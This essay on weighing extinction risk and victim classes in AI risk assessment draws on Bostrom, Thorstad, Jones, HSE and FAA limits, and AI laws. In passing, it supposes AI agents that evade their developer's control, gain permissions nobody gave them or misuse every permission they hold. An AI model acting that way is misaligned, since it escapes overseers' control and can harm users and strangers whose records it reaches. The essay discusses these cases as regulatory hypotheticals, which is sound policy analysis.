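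*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live at once if they settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, there would be 10²³ people at a time. A larger estimate replaces biological people with computer simulations of minds. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² operations a second from each star and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷, which gives 10³⁸ lives a century. The smaller estimate requires interstellar travel, and the larger one also requires software that can have experiences. Both estimate how many people could exist, and the actual population might never get that large.

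These numbers favour reducing the risk of extinction over settling space sooner. Even on the smaller estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses over 10¹³ possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

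He thought the second premise assumed little, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation that could settle the stars could probably provide decent conditions. Others are less confident, and Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future generations exist. People who hold a person-affecting view reject the third premise, so they do not count the 10¹⁴ missing lives.

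### How long humanity would last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these numbers are too large, even for someone who accepts all three premises. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in six every century. If people survive this century, they can expect only about five more, because they face the same risk in each one. (With a risk of r per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r.) At ten billion lives a century, that makes 50 billion future people instead of 10¹⁴. A 1% chance of extinction now would then mean an expected loss of 500 million future lives, about six times the 80 million expected deaths among the living.

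Oddly, the higher people estimate the risk of human extinction to be in every century, the fewer future people they can expect to save by preventing extinction in this one.

Thorstad also criticises how others have done the calculation. Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the total risk over the whole future, which is much harder to achieve than a one-point reduction in the risk this century. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, the risk would have to average less than about one in two million per century. Thorstad also questions the assumption that people will fill the space available to them, since birth rates have fallen in many countries as they became richer.

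The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with one version of this reply, in which we may live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. But the assessor can expect 10¹⁴ future people only if the risk falls to about 1 in 10,000 per century and stays there. Greater wealth might help reduce the risk, but it would also put dangerous technology within reach of more people.

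However, she doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. If there is a 1% chance of such a long, safe future, a 1% risk of extinction now still means an expected loss of 10¹⁰ future lives, which is 125 times the expected deaths among the living. Thorstad's objection greatly reduces the expected loss of future lives, but that loss still exceeds the expected deaths among the living unless she puts the chance of a long, safe future below about 1 in 12,500.

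### Tiny chances and unknown effects

It's uncomfortable for the assessment to depend on such an unlikely future, and larger population estimates make this worse. If 10²³ people lived at a time for a billion years, there would be about 10³⁰ lives. An action with a one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction would then be worth more than one that was certain to save everyone alive today. Anyone could demand money for a hopeless project by citing a large enough future population.

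The assessor could ignore very small chances, say those below one in a million, but she would then miss large risks made up of many small ones. If 10,000 companies each ran an AI system with a one in two million chance of killing everyone, each could ignore its own risk, yet together they would create a risk of about 1 in 200. The assessor could instead cap the value of the future, so that extra lives eventually add almost nothing. This avoids the absurd results, but the answer then depends on where she sets the cap.

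Many researchers think the risk from AI is too large for this objection to apply. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This is a good reply for a government, which might cut the risk noticeably, but a weaker one for a single company deciding whether to run one more safety test, because the chance that the test will prevent extinction may be extremely small.

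Another objection is that we don't know enough about long-run effects to calculate with them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more explosive.

Suppose the assessor thinks a safety rule has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10¹⁴ future people, the rule saves an expected two billion lives. If she swaps the 51 and the 49, the rule loses an expected two billion lives, and nobody can estimate such odds to within two percentage points.

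Extinction is easier to evaluate than most events, as defenders of the argument can reply, because we at least know that nobody would come afterwards. But the assessor still doesn't know which rules make extinction less likely. She has the same problem if she counts only the living, in which case the rule either saves 160,000 lives or causes that many deaths. Her guess is no more likely to be right when she includes future people, though much more depends on it.

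### Spending to protect people alive now

The risk to people alive today may justify a great deal of caution, even if an assessor doesn't count future people. Shulman and Thornley tested this using the US government's usual method of cost-benefit analysis. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these, they calculated that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

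They then considered a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The precautions are therefore worth their cost even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing.

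Several of these assumptions are cautious, especially the 7% discount rate. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a guess, supported mainly by the thought that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. But the result would hold even if the reduction were somewhat smaller, since about 0.08 points would be enough when counting only Americans alive today.

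Biological precautions account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. On their assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but expecting it still requires some reason to think the research would work.

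Jones's 2025 paper considers AI alone. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use for a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average GDP per head. How much a country should spend also depends on whether spending reduces the risk. With s for the share of income spent on reducing it, his formula is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

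Jones's rough lower figures are 1% for the risk, 0.01 for effectiveness (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%) and 180 years of consumption for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending almost 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

His main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. Assuming a 0.5% risk instead lowers this to 8.3%. Spending little or nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

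The exact percentages are unreliable. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, in a *Discussion* of the paper, called it admirably bold but pointed to huge uncertainty about the underlying numbers. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. It is particularly hard to know how effective the spending would be, because nobody has ever spent even 1% of GDP on making AI safe. Still, people alive now have so much to lose that the case for spending more holds even if the estimates are far off.

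Future people matter more in deciding when to stop spending. Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best precautions would already be in place. In their example, two precautions each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation, but the first lowers it from 1% to 0.5% and the second only from 0.5% to 0.25%. This may be too optimistic about AI, where the most effective precaution could be an expensive one, such as not building the most powerful systems for a long time.

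### When people alive now might prefer speed

An assessment that counts only people alive today favours caution when safety costs only money, but it can favour speed when safety means waiting for a technology that would save their lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom pointed out that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives.

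His 2026 paper works this out for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

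(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, and if it added none, there would be no reason to accept any risk for the sake of a longer life. The promise of very long lives therefore does most of the work in the argument.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. Waiting a few years could be better than either, and Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The formula gives a delay of about nine years, after which the risk would be 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose about an 80% chance of a much longer life.

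That death rate is too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, although most deaths come late in life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, but at a rate of about 1%, the best delay in this example would be between 15 and 20 years.

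Counting future people lengthens the wait before launch further. The table keeps the 50% risk and the yearly reduction of a tenth, but changes who counts and how much is lost by waiting a year. The last two rows assume the future lasts a million years if the launch succeeds.

| Who counts | Cost of waiting another year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 9 years | 19% |
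| People alive now, at a more realistic death rate | About 1% of them die | 15–20 years | 6–10% |
| Everyone, if other causes of extinction are a threat until launch | 0.1% chance of losing the whole future | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone, with no other threat of extinction | A millionth of the future | About 100 years | 0.001% |

In the last two rows, a person who dies while waiting is a loss, but people born later will still enjoy the benefits. Someone who counts only the living can't count those later people as replacements, so waiting looks much worse under that restriction, even though extinction also looks less bad.

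Some of Bostrom's other assumptions favour longer delays. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and allowing for this aversion to risk makes waiting more attractive. So does discounting later years of life, unless life after superintelligence would also be much better. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

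In a 2023 paper, Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to how rich people are (an η of 1 in the Ramsey formula), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one in three chance of extinction. With an η of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the AI isn't worth using in either case. Jones says he made these risks up to illustrate the trade-off.

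Population size cancels out of this calculation, because everyone who would lose their life in an extinction would otherwise share in the growth. Adding future people therefore doesn't always favour caution. It does when they would lose from an extinction but gain little from taking the risk now, as when a twenty-year delay would cause living people to lose their lives but take almost nothing from later generations.

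Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, which agrees with Bostrom's result. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, accounted for economic growth that would happen without AI, which weakened the case for accepting high risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

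### Replies to Bostrom's 2026 paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström responded angrily in *Full speed ahead*, which treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description is partly fair. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach superintelligence sooner than would happen by default, but he also recommends a pause in many of them and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

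A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to ignore that caveat and quote the paper as a general argument for speed. The reply was that Bostrom wouldn't endorse the stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complex view. According to the introduction to that version, he had originally planned to analyse the timing for future generations too, but set this aside because the text was getting too long.

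A more basic problem with Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery is that a heart patient decides whether to risk his own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks everybody's. Bostrom recognises that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones. A healthy 20-year-old could reasonably complain that a company had gambled with her life for the sake of people who had less to lose, even if the gamble raised average life expectancy.

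Another reply in the same discussion defended the focus on existing people by pointing out that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since they care relatively little about foreigners. That is a fair description of how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right.

People alive now also care about what happens after they die. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people supposed that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should count what citizens are willing to pay to address such concerns. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year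 on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

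## Ways of building the weights into a risk assessment

An assessor who thinks some victims deserve extra weight or care has to turn that view into something a company or regulator can use. She could multiply the expected deaths in each class by a weight. She could set a separate limit for each class and reject any option that exceeds any of these limits. Or she could require a procedure, such as a public consultation, whenever a system endangers people in a particular class.

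### One choice, three devices

Suppose a railway is choosing between two AI systems to control its trains. System A keeps a driver in every cab and brakes hard when something is on the line. System B has no drivers on board and brakes more gently, which protects passengers but makes level crossings more dangerous. The railway expects these deaths over twenty years:

| System | Operators | Other employees | Users | Bystanders | Total |
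|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If all deaths count equally, B is better. If a bystander's death counts w times as much as anyone else's, A scores 6 + w and B scores 2 + 3w. The scores are equal when w is 2, so A is better at any higher weight.

A multiplier makes the trade-off easy to see, and anyone who disagrees with the weight can change it. Even when two options are both terrible, it still ranks one above the other.

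A limit of two expected bystander deaths rules out B, however much weight bystander deaths are given. The railway has to choose A, although A results in two more deaths in total. Someone who thinks a bystander's death is only slightly worse than a passenger's would consider that too many. Options with 1.9 and 0.1 expected bystander deaths are also equally acceptable under the limit. But the railway can't justify exceeding the limit by saving more passengers, which is what people want if they think bystanders have a right to a certain level of safety.

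Multipliers and limits can only sort options that somebody has already proposed. A consultation may improve one of the options, though it doesn't decide between A and B. People who live near the line might point out that most of the danger comes from two crossings beside a school, where trains could slow down at the start and end of the day. If that cuts B's bystander deaths from three to one, B is better than A at any weight and also satisfies the limit.

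A railway can also hold a consultation and ignore the results. Williams and Yampolskiy require an ethics committee when bystanders or future people could suffer significant damage, but this requirement has a similar weakness because they don't explain how the committee should reach a decision.

Future people can't take part in a consultation, so someone has to represent them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A representative like this can safely assume that people in a century won't want to be poisoned, but has to guess what they will want on questions about landscape or culture, which is difficult.

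### Adding deaths a century later

Suppose system A also needs large batteries, and the railway will bury the waste from them. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the waste will leak into a town's water a century from now and kill 4,000 people, which adds four expected deaths. With a weight of 3 for bystanders and 1 for everyone else, including future people, the scores are:

| Treatment of the later deaths | A | B | Better system |
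|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9 | 11 | A |
| Counted in full | 13 | 11 | B |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 9.2 | 11 | A |

The railway's choice switches from B to A when the discount rate rises above about 0.7%. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the experts' median rate of pure time preference was 0.5%, at which the railway would choose B, and their mean was 1.1%, at which it would choose A.

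Limits create a different problem, because they can rule out both systems. If the railway may cause no more than two expected deaths among bystanders and one among future people, the first limit rules out B and the second rules out A. The railway then has to find a third system or keep the trains it has. That is good if it makes the engineers look for a safer battery, but bad if the railway keeps old trains that kill twenty people in the same period.

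### British limits for workers and the public

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses separate limits for workers and the public. It regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, a company must reduce a risk above the limit "almost irrespective of cost". If the risk is below the limit, the company must make it as low as is reasonably practicable. Once the risk is broadly acceptable, the company can usually rely on established good practice.

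The approach came from nuclear power. HSE published the first version in 1988 in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended it to other industries. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* uses similar boundaries for the risk that rockets pose to individuals.

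Most workers face a risk far below the limit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the limit.

HSE's limits apply to the risk each person faces, not to the number of deaths, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't mean that HSE gives a bystander ten times the moral weight of a worker. Suppose a plant has 50 workers and 100,000 neighbours, all exactly at their limits. On average, it would kill one worker every twenty years and ten neighbours every year. The individual limits alone would allow this plant, but HSE would not accept it, because it also has criteria for accidents that kill many people at once.

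British radiation limits differ even more between the classes. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, the yearly limit is 20 millisieverts for adult employees and 1 for members of the public. Until 2000, the limits were 50 and 5. The 2017 regulations kept the limits at 20 and 1.

The ratio between the two classes therefore doubled from 10 to 20, though both became safer. A bystander's cancer presumably didn't become twice as important. There are also reasons for a lower public limit that don't involve moral weight. For example, the public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, and passers-by don't wear badges that measure their dose.

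### American limits for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. It divides the public into people who do critical jobs at or beside the launch site and everyone else. FAA (2026) announced in March that all licensing would now take place under a single rule, Part 450. The limits for each launch, from eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online copy of the regulations, are:

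| Measure | Neighbouring staff | Rest of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties in the whole group | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that any one person becomes a casualty | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A casualty is someone who dies or is seriously injured. eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* defines neighbouring staff as people who have nothing to do with the launch but are needed at the site for safety, security or other critical tasks.

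The rule therefore allows a guard at the next launch pad to face ten times the risk allowed for a cleaner, even if the same company employs them both. When it proposed the rule, the FAA (2019) explained that the site needs its guards during a launch but can go without cleaning for a while. It saw no need to require special training for the higher limit. The US Air Force and NASA go further and put neighbouring staff in the same risk category as the people running the launch.

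This argument is about the drawbacks of sending people away. It gives no reason to think that a guard's death matters less than a cleaner's. An assessor who took a weight from these limits would also have to choose between them, because the guard's limit is ten times higher for individual risk but only twice as high for the whole group.

Individual and collective limits are both useful. With only an individual limit of 1 in a million, a rocket could fly over a city of five million people and cause five expected casualties. The collective limit prevents this because it allows only 100 people to face the maximum individual risk. Without an individual limit, a company could concentrate nearly all the danger on one household.

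The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk can grow with the number of launches. Each member of a family living beside a site with 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000. HSE's limit for the public is the same, though the American figure includes serious injuries.

The FAA also limits how bad an accident could be. An operator can comply by showing that a foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties outside the controlled area. Otherwise, it needs a way to end the flight safely or a vehicle that has proved reliable enough. This is one answer to people who fear rare catastrophes more than frequent small accidents, because a low chance of failure doesn't by itself make a very destructive failure acceptable under the rule.

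The limits are also harder to avoid than most of the FAA's other safety requirements. A company can usually propose a different method that is equally safe, but FAA (2020) requires a waiver for the main risk limits. The company has to apply at least 60 days ahead and explain why the launch would be in the public interest and wouldn't jeopardise public safety.

FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* requires companies to get the informed consent of people on board, while the general public gets an acceptable level of safety. Suppose a tourist rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of killing its six passengers. That is 0.12 expected deaths, or 1,200 times the collective limit for the public, yet the flight could still meet the public limits. Relying on consent is defensible for adults who know the odds and fly for fun, but it would be much harder to defend for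 robotaxi passengers who had accepted the terms of service on their way to work.

The same people can also belong to different classes for different purposes. Neighbouring staff count as third parties when the FAA decides how much liability insurance a launch needs. The calculation normally includes third-party losses with a probability as low as 1 in 10 million. In 2019, the FAA proposed raising that threshold to 1 in 100,000 for neighbouring staff, which would leave out their rarer losses.

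The launch rules set no separate limit for future people and mostly cover debris, explosions and toxic gas during a flight. Slow contamination falls largely under environmental law. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) announced a proposal in July that would let the agency waive environmental laws it considers unnecessary, but not requirements that protect public health and safety. The FAA's reading of that exception may determine whether it would cover people born long after a launch.

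### Yucca Mountain

The best-known limit protecting future people covers Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for a person living near the site, and applied it for 10,000 years. A federal court rejected the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised covering the period when the dose would be highest, which could come much later. The EPA's 2008 standard kept the original limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 1 millisievert a year from then up to a million years.

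The standard gives everyone the same protection for the first 10,000 years. If deaths were instead discounted at 3% a year, a death in 10,000 years would count for less than 1/10^128 of a death today.

Someone born just after the 10,000-year period ends could lawfully receive nearly seven times the dose allowed for someone born just before. The EPA's main reason for the higher limit was that predictions that far ahead are less certain, but this uncertainty doesn't make radiation less harmful to the people who receive it. The later limit is still no weaker than the British limit for the public today.

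### A multiplier in official use

HSE also uses something close to a class multiplier when it judges how much a company should spend on safety. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies this test by dividing the cost by the benefit and comparing the result with a "disproportion factor".

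HSE gives its inspectors rules of thumb, dating back to the Sizewell B inquiry, for how much a company must spend on a precaution relative to its benefit. The benefit is multiplied by a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Suppose a precaution would prevent 0.1 expected deaths and the assessor values preventing a death at £2 million, so the benefit is £200,000. The company would have to spend up to £600,000 if the precaution protects workers, £400,000 if it protects members of the public at low risk, and £2 million if it protects members of the public at high risk.

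On these figures, workers get more protection than members of the public whose risk is low. The factor depends partly on the size of the risk. This is consistent with a judge's remark, quoted by HSE, that cost should get less weight as the risk grows. HSE has no formula for the factor and expects inspectors to judge each case.

The factors compare safety with money, so the railway shouldn't use them to choose between A and B. A factor of 10 means the railway should pay more than the usual value of a life to protect someone in great danger, not that it may let nine workers die to save that person.

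### Discount rates and foreign victims in Circular A-4

When American agencies compare the costs and benefits of a regulation, they follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, they use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and may add a lower rate if the regulation has important effects on later generations. They focus on effects on US citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately.

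The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023. It replaced the two rates with a main rate of 2%, which falls for effects in the distant future, and gave agencies more freedom to include foreign effects in their main analysis. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

These changes could reverse the railway's decision. Suppose the chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 200, so there are 20 expected deaths a century from now. At a discount rate of 3%, they count as about one death, A scores 10 and B scores 11, so A is better. At 2%, they count as nearly three deaths and A scores almost 12, so B is better. The railway would switch systems after an election even if nobody had learned anything new about the batteries.

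The rules about foreigners matter just as much for a case like the dam above a border, which saves a net 11 citizens a year but kills 20 foreigners downstream. The 2003 version would put those 20 deaths in a separate part of the analysis, where a minister or official could still see them. The 2023 version might have let an agency include them in the main total, which would then show a net loss of nine lives.

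Both versions allow agencies to convert deaths into money before discounting, so the weight given to future deaths also depends on how agencies value a life in future years. HSE starts from the British Treasury's discount rate of 3.5% but explicitly raises the value of preventing a death by about 2% a year as people get richer, which leaves an effective rate of 1.5%. At that rate, 100 deaths 25 years from now count as 69 deaths today, rather than the 42 they would count as at 3.5%. HSE uses lower rates for effects more than 30 years away.

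### What AI rules do

AI rules rarely sort victims by their relation to the system. California's SB 53, a 2025 law about the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The threshold for deaths and injuries counts the developer's employees the same as members of the public.

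SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. One victim is enough to require a report, and again it doesn't matter who the victim is.

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it causes even one death or serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Some of these could harm people who live later, but the definition doesn't mention future generations. Companies report serious incidents to the authorities of the EU country where the incident happened, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would receive a report about a victim outside the EU.

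Another part of the Act is closer to a procedure based on classes, because public bodies and some companies will have to describe the categories of people likely to be affected by certain high-risk systems, and the harm each might suffer, before using them. A welfare office, for example, would have to consider claimants who never chose its software. The Act doesn't require the office to give their interests more weight or to consult them.

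Developers' safety frameworks have mostly been about the size of the harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Neither company set a separate threshold for bystanders.

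At that scale, separate thresholds would make little difference, because most of the victims would be bystanders. They would matter more for ordinary accidents. Deleting the files of an agent's own user and deleting a stranger's medical records are both far less harmful than causing thousands of deaths, but the stranger has a complaint that the user doesn't.

A limit like the FAA's 1 in a million would be hard to apply to such an agent. The FAA requires launch operators to use statistically valid methods whose results match the evidence from previous accidents and tests, or are more cautious than it. Engineers know a lot about how debris falls, but nobody can calculate, even to within a factor of ten, the chance that a new AI agent will act outside its instructions.

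The FAA's limit on the consequences of a failure would be easier to adapt, since it assumes that the failure happens. A company could assume that its agent will misuse every permission it has, and count the people outside the company whose records the agent could reach. A regulator might then forbid any agent that could reach the records of more than 10,000 such people, unless the company had a tested way to stop it in time. The limit of 10,000 would be arbitrary, and an agent might gain permissions nobody gave it, but the company could at least check whether it had complied.

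### Counting consent twice

Assessors can easily count the same reason for extra protection more than once. Suppose the railway's assessor gives bystanders a weight of 1.5 because they haven't agreed to the risk, and a colleague multiplies this by another 1.5 because they can't opt out. The weight is now 2.25. In the original comparison, without the battery waste, a weight above 2 leads the railway to choose A. But being unable to opt out is a large part of what makes the lack of consent serious. If the assessor counts it once, the weight is 1.5 and the railway chooses B, which has two fewer expected deaths than A.

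The same thing can happen when she combines devices. She might set a strict limit on the risk to bystanders because they haven't consented, then give them a higher weight for the same reason when comparing the options that pass. This can be justified, since the limit may protect each person's right to basic safety while the weight reflects the smaller complaint they still have when the risk is below the limit. But she should be able to explain what the weight adds, and lack of consent can't be the whole explanation for both.

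### Turning bystanders into users

If bystanders get a higher weight or a stricter limit, a company can improve its results by putting them in another class. Suppose the railway launches an app that tells people when a crossing will close, and its terms of service describe anyone with an account as a user of the railway's AI system who accepts its risks. If two of the three bystanders whom system B is expected to kill will have an account, the railway could count those two as users instead.

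B now has three expected deaths among users and one among bystanders. At a bystander weight of 3, its score falls from 11 to 7, while A still scores 9. B is also now within the limit of two bystander deaths. But unless the app's warnings work, just as many people will die at the crossings.

AI companies could easily do this. A firm whose agent reads its customers' email could add a line to every outgoing message saying that anyone who replies accepts the firm's terms. The people who reply would still be dealing with the customer, not the firm, and most would never read the line.

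The launch rules are harder to manipulate because the FAA defines the public as people who aren't involved in supporting the launch. A visitor to the launch site is still a member of the public, whatever form she signed at the gate. A site's operator might try to move more staff into the class with the looser limit by calling their jobs critical, but the FAA partly prevents this by classifying administrative, maintenance and cleaning work as routine. An AI regulator could likewise define a user as someone the system is meant to serve, regardless of what the terms of service call her.

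### False precision

The comparison of 9.2 with 11 depends on a guess that the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 2,500, A is better at a bystander weight of 3 even without discounting. No study of buried batteries is likely to distinguish those two probabilities a century ahead.

Some risk figures are upper bounds rather than best estimates. The Open University explains that a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, so the actual risk is probably lower and could be zero. If the assessor uses an upper bound for the leak but a best estimate for the crossings, A will look worse than it should. This is most likely to happen with estimates for future people, because their risks are the least known, and those people would then get extra weight that nobody had decided to give them.

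Misplaced confidence is common with limits, too. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's publication on tolerable risk. A company that calculates a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 for its neighbours hasn't shown that the risk is below the 1 in 10,000 limit, because its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

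Nick Stern, who later led the British review of climate change, wrote in the foreword to HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* that such techniques still require good judgement. HSE doesn't allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the only argument for rejecting a precaution. It also expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. For the railway, counting the later deaths in full, the results are:

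| Chance of a fatal leak | Expected later deaths | A is better if a bystander's weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Someone who gives bystanders a weight of 2 or less can choose B without settling the argument about the leak, but at a weight of 3 they need to know more about the batteries.
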